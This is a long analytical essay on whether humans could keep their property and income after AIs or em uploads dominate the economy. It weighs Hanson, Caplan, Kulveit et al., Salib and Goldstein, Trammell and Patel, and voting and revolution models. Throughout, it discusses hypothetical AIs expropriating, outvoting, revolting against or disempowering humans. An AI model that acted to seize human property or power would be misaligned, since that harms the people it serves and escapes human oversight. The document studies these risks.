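Hanson wrote that someone forced to emigrate would want a country that needed their skills, sold the things they liked cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. They would not look for a nation of sickly people or compare countries by their answers to a survey of values. Someone choosing a country to retire in could worry less about whether it needed their skills. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will be in the retiree's position and will mostly need neighbours who respect their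 property. Hanson thought their "retirement income" would then buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world, though not a central one.

His reasons for expecting such neighbours, taken from the post and the book, are these:

1. AIs will have disputes with one another and will need law, including property law, to settle them peacefully.
2. Humans will hold their property under the same legal, financial and political system, or a closely connected one.
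3. Anyone who takes human property will therefore weaken the other claims that the system protects, including those of AIs.
4. AIs will also have social ties to particular humans, which will make them more reluctant.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that we don't kill retirees and take their belongings, partly because that would threaten the institutions we all rely on and partly because we know many retirees personally. He granted that workers today expect to retire, whereas ems do not expect to become human. But retired ems would be similarly vulnerable, so they would have reason to defend the same rules.

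Hanson called this only "a reasonable hope". When Caplan criticised it as weak reassurance, Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that a reasonable hope was "quite different from 'don't worry'".

The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which we could prove that AI systems, and any systems they built, would always have benign values. In Overcoming Bias' *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggested that people could protect themselves more easily and safely by enforcing contracts through which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. A retiree could, for example, leave money in a trust that pays its AI manager each year for following her wishes. If courts enforced such contracts consistently for everyone, later generations would hesitate to break them, for fear that other contracts would fail too.

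### Whether AIs need law among themselves

Large economies seem to need law. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan suggested to Salib, a law professor, that reputation might matter more than courts, since few people would go to court over a stolen phone. Salib agreed that reputation matters, but said that systems relying on it alone tend to be small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Strangers who make large deals need courts to enforce them.

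AIs might manage without courts more easily than people can. Copies of one mind may trust each other more than strangers do, and an agent can already hold the key to its own cryptocurrency wallet. But a key can't protect a field or a power station, so AIs would still need a way to settle who owns such things.

One reader of the 2009 post raised the more serious problem that a single AI or group might control everything. Law restrains the powerful only where several powers check each other. A single ruling power would have no rivals to keep the peace with, so Hanson's first reason would not apply to it.

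His argument also assumes that AIs have property to lose. Today's AI workers own nothing, so they would lose nothing directly if property law became less secure. Their human owners would lose a great deal, but those owners are the people the law is supposed to protect. The argument therefore fits a world of self-owning AIs much better than one in which firms own them all.

### Whether anyone could single humans out

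If a government seized property from everyone who lives on rent, AI landowners would expect to lose their land too. A law that took property only from biological humans would frighten them much less, because it could never apply to an AI. Governments have often taken one group's property while protecting another's. The United States took land from Native American nations while it built a dependable system of land titles for settlers.

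Hanson's answer, which predates his proposal for retirement contracts, is to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent and to use the same institutions for disputes within each group and between them. The more financial claims humans and AIs have on each other, the more AIs a seizure of human property would hurt. If a woman owns land worth 10 million dollars and has borrowed 4 million against it from AI savers, cancelling her title could leave the savers without collateral. A government could avoid this by honouring the loan and taking the other 6 million.

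A rule can also harm humans without mentioning them. In a comment on Hanson's reply to Chalmers, a reader imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive, but newcomers would have to buy their own at market rates. This would not break any contract or take anyone's title to property, and the reader asked what grounds ten billion humans would have to object.

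The same reader suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth. This is less convincing, because inflation destroys the value of cash and bonds but not of land or shares, and it would hurt AI lenders too. It would still ruin a human living on a fixed pension while barely affecting an AI that kept its wealth in hardware.

### Large holdings and small institutions

Hanson's third reason holds only if AIs would lose more by seizing human property than they would gain. In the valley, the 25 human owners collect 2,500 of the 5,000 sacks harvested each year. Suppose seizing their land damaged trust in contracts so badly that the harvest fell permanently by a twentieth. The copies would lose 250 sacks a year but gain nearly ten times that from the land. If humans owned only one of the 25 fields and AIs owned the rest, the same damage would outweigh the 100 sacks gained by seizing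 that field.

Hanson's argument weakens as the human share of wealth grows. A rise in the value of human property makes little difference if the economy grows with it. The argument protects humans best when they own a modest part of a rich economy, whereas Korinek's result favours humans who keep as much of the land as they can. Large owners can pay for better lawyers and guards, but may need AIs to do both jobs.

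Human institutions could also shrink until only humans relied on them. If AIs settled nearly all their business through their own arbitrators, closing every human court would disturb few of them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson says ems may hold back from expropriating humans if they rely on the same or closely interconnected systems. This reason for restraint would last only as long as the ems relied on those systems, whatever the origin of their laws. AIs that had only started out under human law could copy the parts they found useful and leave out human owners' property rights.

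Hanson's proposal to entrench retirement contracts relies more on history, since long practice can make people keep following a rule after its original purpose is gone. Habit offers some protection, but less than dependence on the rule would, because an AI that broke the rule without suffering harm would show the others that they could do the same.

### Caplan's obedient workforce

Caplan also expected humans to be rich, but for a different reason. He argued on Econlib that humans would copy docile minds, which would be unlikely to rebel. In his summary on Bet On It, he concluded that as long as AIs were robot-like, humans would stay in charge of politics and business, and the AIs would not dominate, expropriate or exterminate them.

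If AIs turned out to have human psychology, however, Caplan expected them to "do terrible things" to the first humans who met them. They would far outnumber the humans, who would own most of the economy while contributing nothing to it. He expected the ems' friendship with humans to fade, and within a few generations the ems would develop a separate identity and social network, which he regarded as a precondition for genocidal conflict.

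Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that the docility of ems mattered little for most of his book. It matters a great deal for human property, though, because Caplan relies on obedient workers to keep humans safe, whereas Hanson relies on ems having property of their own.

Caplan's comparison of humans with shareholders works because courts and police outside a company hold its employees to account. If AIs also staffed the courts and the police, the human shareholders would have to trust the AIs themselves. A docile AI protects only the person it obeys, and might help that person take someone else's land. Caplan's argument therefore gives better support for the claim that some humans would remain in control than for the claim that most would keep their property. It also assumes that competition between AI makers would not make AIs less docile.

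### Whether institutions need the people they serve

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the source of the idea Davidson disputed, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question whether human institutions would go on serving humans. They argue that states and markets have served people fairly well because they could not run without people. A person can buy a coffee because thousands of others are paid to grow, ship and brew it, and she has money because she does something useful herself. Wages have stayed at about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent.

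States similarly needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave even autocratic governments a reason to educate their citizens and keep them content. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after about two generations of such investment. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have little reason to make sure its citizens were represented.

Hanson's argument concerns theft, whereas the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe could all be lawful. Competition pushes firms to let AIs make more decisions, and those firms then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Humans might keep legal title to all their property while the law allowed them to do less and less with it.

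Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", humans remain wealthy, perhaps wealthier than today, but no longer steer the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is close to Hanson's comfortable place away from the centre. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss, while Hanson was content for humans to "watch it all in wonder", so this part of their disagreement is about what makes a future good rather than what will happen.

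They disagree about the facts of the harsher outcome. Kulveit and colleagues point to competition for land and energy, and also suggest that producers might stop supplying goods for humans once humans made up a small enough share of the market. A small share alone seems a weak reason to stop, because a few billion people with money would still be profitable to feed, however large the market for chips became, unless food needed land or factories that AIs would pay more for. A small share is a better reason to worry about people whose income doesn't grow with the economy.

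Today's retirees are evidence against the strong form of the claim, since governments protect their savings even though retirees pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army. But retirees also vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire too. Kulveit and colleagues add that every government in history, however brutal, has depended on human labour, which limited how badly it could fail its people. If so, we can't learn from history how institutions behave once that dependence ends.

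*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to all gradual scenarios, including this one, because they assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans slowly lose power. That assumption may not hold. If neglect by the state led to unrest or collapse while chip factories still needed human engineers, AI progress would slow, and governments would have a reason to look after people again.

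### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can, so that they have a reason to value humans as trading partners. Barnett made a similar case in moral and practical terms, and Salib and Goldstein add a model from game theory.

In the model, humans and AIs can attack or leave each other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

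Ordinary trade can help, because a court can enforce a contract in which an AI supplies a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each side gains 3 points per deal, and they can make another deal the next day. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 points from a surprise attack.

The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. Their calculation values distant gains the same as immediate ones, and they say that discounting would in general only increase the number of deals needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, and trade never beats attack. Trade can win only if the decline is less than 0.06 percent per deal, or roughly 20 percent a year for partners who trade every day. Salib and Goldstein stress that the point values are only illustrative, but patient partners with a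 lot to trade are much safer than impatient ones with little.

They support the model with evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, each side had something to offer that the other could not simply take.

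Humans might not be left in comfortable retirement. A worker's labour is lost if the worker is gone, but land stays just as fertile without its owner. In the valley, the AI copies pay human landlords 2,500 sacks a year for soil that would yield as much without the landlords. As human income shifts from wages to rent, AIs gain less from trading with humans but could still gain their land by attacking them.

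Salib and Goldstein reply that human labour may stay valuable for longer than many people expect, because of comparative advantage. While computing power is scarce, an AI may prefer to use it for its own projects and pay people to do lesser jobs. But more AI workers can be made as needed, so a person's pay, like the cook's in the earlier example, falls as the cost of making another AI falls. Salib told Filan that the model also fails if AIs become so strong that they have nothing to fear from humans.

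Salib and Goldstein also explain why they would not only grant AIs a right not to be switched off. The right would be a gift from humans, so AIs would doubt that humans would keep honouring it. It is also fragile, because no version of it keeps the peace when Salib and Goldstein lower the prize for a surprise attack from 5,000 to 3,999 points. A human rentier with nothing to sell would be in the same position as those AIs, because her property rights would be a gift from the AIs.

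Property rights for AIs could still help protect human property, because they would give AIs claims of their own to protect, as Hanson's argument requires. Trade might keep the peace while people are still useful, and by the end of that time AIs and humans might share so many banks, funds and courts that neither could safely attack the other's holdings.

### What each account predicts

The strongest case for retirement combines these two arguments. It holds that AIs will acquire property gradually, under laws that humans wrote, and that no group of them will be strong enough to do without those laws. If this is right, AI savers would probably invest in the same funds and rely on the same courts as humans, and would probably oppose a government that tried to cancel humans' property titles, even if it promised to spare the AIs' own. The human share of wealth would probably fall while the amount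 humans can buy kept rising.

The strongest objection to the retirement argument is that humans could lose out without anyone cancelling their property rights. Governments would spend less on schools, health and elections as taxes on wages stopped paying for them, and would rewrite the rules on land, energy and money to suit the firms that paid most of the taxes. People with little property would be in trouble long before anyone threatened the rich. Caplan predicts neither that AIs will save nor that control will drift away from humans, and he sees the danger in AIs that resemble people too closely.

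For the first years, all three would look much alike, with rising human wealth and few seizures. The first difference would probably appear in public budgets, as wages fell and the taxes on them shrank. If governments kept supporting people who no longer contributed, that would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' view. It would be only weak evidence for Hanson's, because human voters could still be the reason for that support, and his argument is about what happens when they are not the reason.

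## Fast AI economies and slow human owners

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's comfortable human retirees would live beside ems who think about 1,000 times faster than they do. He therefore expected humans to adapt only modestly before the era ended. He thought most large changes in human life would come from outside, through wars, new products, and shifts in wages, interest rates and land rents. Even if ems had good reasons to respect human property, they would have many more chances than humans to change their minds each calendar year. Human wealth could also grow more slowly than the economy, and owners might learn of a decision long after anyone could undo it.

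### A small risk, repeated

In his 2016 review on Econlib, Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so he put the chance per human year at around 40 percent. This implies about a hundred generations a year. The chance that all of them leave human property alone is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

which leaves a 39 percent chance that one of them does not. Over the two years that Hanson's era might last, the risk would reach 63 percent.

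The yearly risk depends heavily on the number of generations. An em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 years in a calendar year, which is only 40 generations of 25 years each. The yearly risk is then 18 percent.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he could offer few guarantees. Caplan answered, again on Econlib, that he was not asking for guarantees. He wanted to know where his argument went wrong, since it implied that humans were "likely to be wiped out" within a year. Hanson had not answered that question, although Caplan was overstating his own result. His figure of 40 percent was less than an even chance, and it was for losing property, not lives.

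Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation has the same independent chance of taking human property. Suppose instead that the risk depends on what kind of society ems form, which we don't know. There is a 90 percent chance that their institutions are solid and no generation ever takes human property, and a 10 percent chance that they are fragile and each generation has a 5 percent chance of taking it. The first generation's risk is again 0.5 percent, but the risk over a hundred generations is just under 10 percent, and it hardly rises after that. Copying makes this version more plausible. Hanson expected uploads to pass on their values much more reliably than parents do, so if one generation respects human property, the next probably will too.

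The risk could also change over time. Caplan predicted on Bet On It that it would rise as ems grew apart from humans. If it climbed steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 percent per generation over a hundred generations, the cumulative risk would be about 63 percent. If it instead started at 0.5 percent and halved every ten generations as respect for human property became a habit, the cumulative risk would level off at about 7 percent. Nobody has evidence for any of these figures, including Caplan's 0.5 percent, which he used only as an example of a small number.

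Faster thinking also doesn't multiply every kind of risk. Ems that think faster could plan a seizure or lose their sympathy for humans sooner, but they would still need calendar time to build an army. Designed AIs might not have generations. The nearest equivalent would be replacing one model with its successor, and the makers could get the training wrong each time.

Caplan's 40 percent a year is about 4 percent a month. In Hanson's economy, an owner's investments would double in a month, so she would still benefit from saving. The share of the economy that humans keep depends largely on how much they save and what they can invest in.

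### How a portfolio falls behind

Suppose the economy doubles 12 times in a year and the human portfolio doubles 10 times. The economy is then 4,096 times larger and human wealth 1,024 times larger, so the human share has fallen to a quarter of what it was. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year and human wealth still doubled 10 times for every 12 doublings of the economy, the same fall would take about 420 years.

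A fast economy does not by itself leave slow owners behind. Someone who owned a thousandth of every company, building and plot of land, and reinvested all the income, would still own a thousandth at the end of the year without making any decisions. An index fund similarly buys a slice of every company on a list, so its owners don't need to understand the companies.

But owners also spend some of their gains on living expenses. If they spend about 22 percent of each month's gains, their portfolio grows by 10 doublings instead of 12, so spending alone could explain the whole gap. Fees also take more if managers charge them more often. A monthly fee of 1 percent of assets would reduce the owner's share by about 11 percent in a year. Companies also sell new shares to pay for expansion. If the price is fair, this doesn't make existing shareholders poorer, but they own a smaller part of a larger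 company unless they buy some of the new shares.

A fund can also hold the wrong companies. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that most growth in the Industrial Revolution went to new sectors and new firms, so an aristocrat with a share of every established business would have missed it. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little money from aristocrats. Even today, nobody can buy a share of every startup. A pension fund can reach some of them through venture capital funds, but middlemen take a cut at every step.

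A reader of that essay replied that humans could keep their share if their AIs were completely loyal, just as the aristocrats would have kept up with the new industries if a tenth of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them. This is a good answer to the problem of missing information, but it assumes that people can make AIs that are both loyal and competitive.

Hanson advised people in 1994 to diversify before uploads arrived, if possible by selling part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He warned that tax laws encouraged them to put too much of their wealth into property. He thought some people who could diversify would not, and would later ask politicians to fix their mistake. He told those who did not want to become highly copied uploads to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

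### Who inherits an automated economy

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two, and when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiplied, so falling returns would no longer limit the concentration of wealth.

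They argue that inequality would be extreme even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They suggest an income Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and poorer households often hold their wealth in a cheap house, which contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

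Large investors also have access to better investments. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Small investors can buy into these firms only indirectly, if at all. AI might make it easier to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns will close completely.

Differences in saving have the largest effect over time. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends half of its income. After 50 years, the family that spends has 117 times its original fortune, but the other has about 77 times as much as that. If a fully reinvested fortune doubled every month, a gap of that size would open in about 15 months.

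Trammell and Patel add that the winners would have to take the right amount of risk. An investment that is equally likely to double or halve in value gains 25 percent on average. Yet someone who repeatedly stakes everything on it typically ends up where she began, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. If she stakes half her wealth each time, it grows by about 6 percent a round. This is the stake given by the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. Hanson expected competition among uploads to favour a similar attitude to risk.

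The economy would therefore end up belonging to the people who start out richest, save the most, invest roughly by the Kelly rule and can bind their descendants to do the same. Patel summarises this outcome as the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. As a remedy, he and Trammell propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the claim that labour's share will go to zero and the claim that such a tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He thinks the debate mixes up separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and whether some investors earn higher returns. Better access to fast-growing firms, for example, would widen inequality even if people kept some of their wages.

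### Owners who never have enough

In *What remains scarce after AGI*, a June 2026 interview, Patel discussed this selection process with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Patel spent part of the conversation on what happens if some humans or AIs value wealth for its own sake.

Suppose one rich woman wants a human therapist and another is content with an AI. If both eventually lose interest in getting richer, this difference need not affect how much they save. But if the second always wants more wealth, perhaps to explore the universe, she will save more and eventually own most of it. Her spending, all of which goes to machines, will then shape the economy. A few people like her would be enough to have this effect.

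One objection in the interview is that most people do not want to accumulate money indefinitely. The great industrialists, for example, wanted to be admired and built libraries. Returns would also fall if most owners had all the capital they wanted, so they would have less reason to keep investing. The reply is that the industrialists died and their heirs or foundations spent the money, whereas an owner who lived indefinitely, or whose trust kept investing after she died, could go on accumulating. The speakers also noted that people might hoard wealth for purposes such as political or religious influence.

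The interview gives another reason why the Rockefellers do not own everything. Before index funds, a family could hardly have kept pace with the whole economy even if it had wanted to, because a few companies produced most of the growth. Index funds made this easier for a while, but much of the growth is now in private companies.

### Who counts as an owner

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but criticizes them for leaving several premises unstated. He says the conclusion requires humans to remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly in a world of much cleverer minds, and have their property rights respected even when they own galaxies. He finds it odd that they consider charitable trusts, but not AIs, as future owners.

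He sees no easy legal solution. He thinks AIs will struggle to do business if they can't own property, but if they can, those told to seek the highest returns will end up with nearly everything, even if nobody steals from humans. A commenter on the essay made the same point and expected the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

Trammell and Patel's reasoning about patience supports this criticism, because an AI could meet all their conditions except starting out rich. The time it would need to match human wealth depends on the size of its first holding. Suppose an AI owns a millionth as much as all humans together and doubles its wealth 12 times a year while human wealth doubles 10 times. It gains on humans by a factor of four each year and catches up after about ten years. Hanson's era would have ended after about two years, when the AI had gained only 16-fold on humans.

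According to Overcoming Bias, Caplan expected humans to keep all wealth permanently, so ems would never own any. If he is right, differences in saving only move wealth from some humans to others, which would still leave many people with very little.

### Why slow people might save more

Being slow has one advantage for savers. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to a fast upload, because she would wait longer, by her own clock, for the same payment. If fast uploads could also build up wealth proportionally faster, market interest rates would rise with their speed, and slower people would be much more tempted to save.

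In an economy that doubles every month, a typical em earns only about 0.8 percent per year of experience. If she needs a return of at least 3 percent to postpone spending, she will spend rather than save. A human with the same tastes can earn 100 percent a month, so she saves almost everything she can. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, humans should then grow richer relative to ems.

Human owners' advantage from patience may not last, because some ems or AI-run funds could be just as patient. Hanson expected the lineages with the highest long-run returns to outcompete the others. Patience also helps only people who already have more than they need to live on.

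The interest is also worth less than it seems. In the interview's example, one robot might turn into a hundred next year, a return of roughly 10,000 percent, while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Robots then become cheap compared with ballet tickets, so the return measured in tickets is far lower. The return measured in land is lower for the same reason.

### Decisions that take human time

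Owners do have to make some decisions, and these often take weeks or years. The table shows what happens in the meantime.

| What the owner waits for | Time for an em at 1,000 times human speed | Growth if the economy doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply the next day | 2.7 years | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| A 90-day notice period | 246 years | 19% | nearly 8-fold |
| A one-year lawsuit | 1,000 years | 2-fold | 4,096-fold |
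| The next election, in four years | 4,000 years | 16-fold | The em era is over |

Fast thinking is dangerous for an owner mainly when someone can complete a harmful act quickly, such as selling a company's patents or merging it with another on bad terms. Fast growth, by contrast, makes old rules and prices out of date. A human landlord who signs a five-year lease at a fixed rent could lose almost all the value of the land for those years, even if the tenant pays on time.

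Governments could also struggle to keep up. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year and puts all new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there after about a decade. If she earns 100 percent, it takes less than a year. In an economy that doubled every month, it would take less than three weeks, and few parliaments could agree on a response in that time.

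Humans could leave standing instructions instead. A trust could hold a share of every asset, reinvest all income above a fixed allowance and refuse to sell land. Some families already use trusts to keep their descendants from spending too fast, and Trammell and Patel think AIs may be better than humans at committing to a policy. Such a trust needs courts that will enforce its terms and an index that adds new kinds of capital as they appear, since a trust set up in 1800 to hold only farms and canals would have missed the railways.

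An AI trustee with more freedom could adapt, but it would have to think as fast as the people it dealt with. If running a mind at human speed costs 100 dollars a year, running it 1,000 times faster costs about 100,000 dollars a year. A billionaire could easily pay this, but people with small savings would have to share a trustee. If 100,000 people shared one, each would pay about a dollar a year, but whoever controlled the trustee would control all their votes and investments.

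Disputes would also need quick decisions. AI judges could apply laws written by humans and leave the most important appeals to people. One speaker in the June interview expected rules that reserve such jobs for humans to be temporary, because a more efficient political system run by AIs would outcompete the alternatives. A country that insisted on human judges might lose business to its rivals, or AIs might stop using its courts.

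The law could also forbid certain transfers until the human owner has had 90 days to object. Fast buyers would pay less for property that came with this delay, and a company that had to wait 90 days before every deal would not survive long. The rule would suit land better, because land can't be moved while its owner decides. A court could still return a field two years later, whereas a company might have sold its machines and closed by then.

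## Whether a poor AI majority would take from a rich human minority

A rule that gives slow owners 90 days to object protects them only while lawmakers keep it. In the valley, 25 human landowners live among 2,500 copies, and each owner receives 100 sacks a year while each copy earns one. If the copies had votes or weapons, they could take the land. Historically, poor majorities have usually taken much less than they could, but most explanations of their restraint depend on facts about humans that may not be true of copies.

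### What the median voter wants

Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) sets out a standard model of redistribution by vote. In the model, everybody pays the same fraction of their earnings in tax, and the government shares out the money equally. Anyone with a below-average income gets back more than they pay, and the poorer they are, the higher the tax they prefer. Under majority rule, the voter with the median income decides the tax rate. A few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so this voter gains from some redistribution and wants more of it as the gap widens.

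The tax stays below 100 percent because people work less when they keep less of their pay. The median voter's preferred rate, t, satisfies

ȳ + t · dȳ/dt = y_d

Here ȳ is average income, dȳ/dt is the change in average income as the tax rises (a negative number), and y_d is the median voter's own income. The left side is the extra money per head that a slightly higher tax brings in, and the right side is the extra tax the median voter pays.

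Suppose average income is 60,000 dollars without a tax and falls by 400 dollars for each percentage point of tax. If we treat the median voter's own earnings as fixed, a median voter who earns 40,000 dollars chooses a tax of 25 percent, and one who earns 20,000 chooses 50 percent. One who doesn't work chooses 75 percent, because any higher rate would raise less money.

In the valley, average income is about 2 sacks, and if copies vote, the median voter is a copy earning 1. This gap depends on the share of output that goes to owners, not on how rich each human is, so it would be the same if one person owned all 25 fields. If land received 10 percent of the harvest instead of half, average income would be only about 11 percent above a copy's wage, and the copies would have little to gain from taking the owners' income.

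Meltzer and Richard's model has no land or capital, so all income comes from work, and taxes are limited mainly because they discourage people from working. Taxing land rent in the valley would not have this effect, because the fields would stay the same size and the copies would go on farming them. Roemer (1998), in *Why the poor do not expropriate the rich*, shows that when two parties compete over redistribution alone and taxes don't discourage anyone, the party of the poor proposes a tax of 100 percent. Human owners of data centres would be somewhat safer than human landowners, because investors would stop building data centres if the tax took all the profit.

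### Why real voters take less

Few democracies have come close to expropriating the rich, and the weaker prediction that more inequality leads to more redistribution has also done badly in empirical tests. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* tested it on American states between 1979 and 1991 and found little support, unlike an earlier test by Meltzer and Richard themselves. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, note that the prediction often fails such tests, and Luo (2021) judges the evidence similarly.

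This record would be more reassuring if the reasons for it applied to copies. One possible reason is that poor voters hope their families will become richer. Benabou and Ok (1998), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, give an example calibrated to the United States in which three quarters of families are always poorer than average, yet two thirds expect above-average incomes in future and so want low taxes for later generations. The longer a tax law will last, the more voters in the example oppose it. Copies at the Malthusian limit cannot expect to become richer, because competition keeps the wages of current and future copies at the cost of their upkeep.

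Poor workers might also leave the property of the rich alone because the savings of the rich pay for machines that raise wages. In a model by the economist Strulik, a poor median voter wants little or no redistribution while capital is scarce, and more once further investment would raise his pay less. But in the valley, better ploughs would lead to more copies, and the wage would stay at 1 sack. A copy that understood this would have no reason to protect its landlord's savings.

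Roemer's own explanation is that elections are about more than money. If the parties also differ over religion, some poor voters will support the party of the rich because it shares their faith. The party of the poor has to compete for these voters. As religion becomes more important to voters, that party's proposed tax falls, possibly to zero, even if most voters would ideally tax everything.

Copies could have disagreements of this kind, for example over whether to allow the deletion of old copies. But the 25 humans would need about 1,240 copies to vote with them to form a majority, and each of those copies would be giving up the chance to double its income. Copies of one mind are also likely to share opinions, so a second issue would cause more division between clans than within them. If the largest clans agreed, the humans would have few poor voters to win over.

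### Counting the votes of copies

All this assumes that copies can vote. Meltzer and Richard attribute much of the growth of government to extending the vote to poorer people, which moved the median voter down the income scale. Giving each copy a vote would move the median voter in the valley from a landowner to a subsistence worker in a single election.

Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, because a voter could make more voters. If hardware could be rented by the day, running a copy on election day would cost 1/365 of a sack. For about 7 sacks, a candidate could run enough temporary copies of a loyal mind to outvote everybody in the valley. If every copy could vote, elections would go to whoever could pay for the most hardware, and at the start that would be the humans.

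Other voting rules lead to very different results. One vote per clan would give five clans five votes against 25 human votes. Even Hanson's 1,000 clans, with 1,000 votes, would have almost no weight against billions of people. Hanson thought large copy families could easily find representatives to send to a legislature, but he did not say how many seats a family should have. Giving a vote only to copies that had run for ten years would stop the election-day trick but still leave long-lived copies with a large majority.

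Human voters could deny copies the vote. The median voter would then be a human, and redistribution would depend on how equally humans owned the land. If most people had lost their wages and a few families held most of the property, a human majority might vote for heavy taxes on the rich before an AI majority did.

Elites sometimes share power with people who could outvote them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argue that they do so when they fear a revolution and nobody believes their promises to redistribute income, since they could break those promises once the threat passes. Giving citizens the vote makes the promise credible because the citizens can then set the taxes themselves.

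The same problem would face humans after they had shared power with AIs. An AI majority could sincerely promise to leave human pensions alone, but a later majority could change the law. Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to resist democracy most when inequality is high and they own land or other assets that governments can easily tax. The human landowners would fit this description closely. In a related paper, they conclude that societies with middling inequality redistribute more than very equal or very unequal ones, partly because they are more likely to keep their democracies. Fear of redistribution led to the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Brazil in 1964. But rich humans would need soldiers to cancel the copies' votes, and by then most of the capable soldiers might be AIs.

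### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson also give a simple condition for a revolution to benefit the poor. Let θ be the share of all income that goes to the rich, and μ the share that a revolution would destroy. The poor receive 1 − θ of income now. After a revolution that takes everything from the rich, they would receive 1 − μ. They gain if

θ > μ

The rich can often prevent the revolution by giving up enough income that the poor would gain nothing more by taking the rest. If taxes and transfers waste nothing, the poor then receive 1 − μ, the same as after a revolution, and the rich keep only μ, the amount a revolution would destroy.

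In the valley, θ is one half. The table shows how much each of the 25 landowners could keep if the copies could act together and the landowners paid them just enough to prevent a revolt. A human needs 10 sacks a year to live.

| Share of the harvest a revolt would destroy | Sacks each landowner keeps |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 100 |
| 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 2% | 4 |

The threat of a revolt that destroyed less than 5 percent of the harvest would thus be enough to push the landowners below subsistence. Whether μ would be that small is hard to judge. Land survives a change of owner, and the copies would lose little by doing without human labour. But chip factories and power grids are easy to damage, and delay also means more lost output when an economy is growing fast. If output doubles every year, a revolt that stops growth for a month leaves the economy about 6 percent smaller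 than it would have been. If output doubles every month, the same revolt leaves it half the size.

Humans might try to raise μ by threatening to wreck the hardware if anyone took their land. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why threats like this often fail. If citizens threatened to blow up the world unless the rich handed over their money, the rich could refuse, since the citizens would rather be poor than dead. Likewise, a human who lost their land but had a decent pension would not carry out the threat. One who was about to starve might, so AIs that took the land would have a reason to leave its former owners enough to live on.

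### The cost of joining in

A revolution that would benefit the poor as a group can still fail to happen. Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the free-rider problem to uprisings. Each citizen would enjoy the better government whether or not he fought for it, but only the fighters risk prison or death, so each prefers to stay at home.

Suppose a successful seizure would raise every copy's income from 1 sack a year to 2, and each extra rebel would raise the chance of success by 1 in 2,500. A copy that cared only about its own income would then gain an expected 0.0004 sacks a year by joining. If it valued its life at 1 sack a year, a one-in-a-thousand risk of deletion would deter it.

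Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player in most of their models, which assumes that the poor can act together. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea*, criticises them for this. Acemoglu and Robinson do discuss how rebels overcome the free-rider problem, mainly by rewarding only those who take part. The Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated and withheld it from those who did not, although its leaders disliked private property. If 250 copies were enough to seize the valley's land and a fifth of the rent were lost in the process, each rebel would receive 8 sacks a year on top of its wage. The other 2,250 would get nothing, and might be no better off under the new landlords than under the old.

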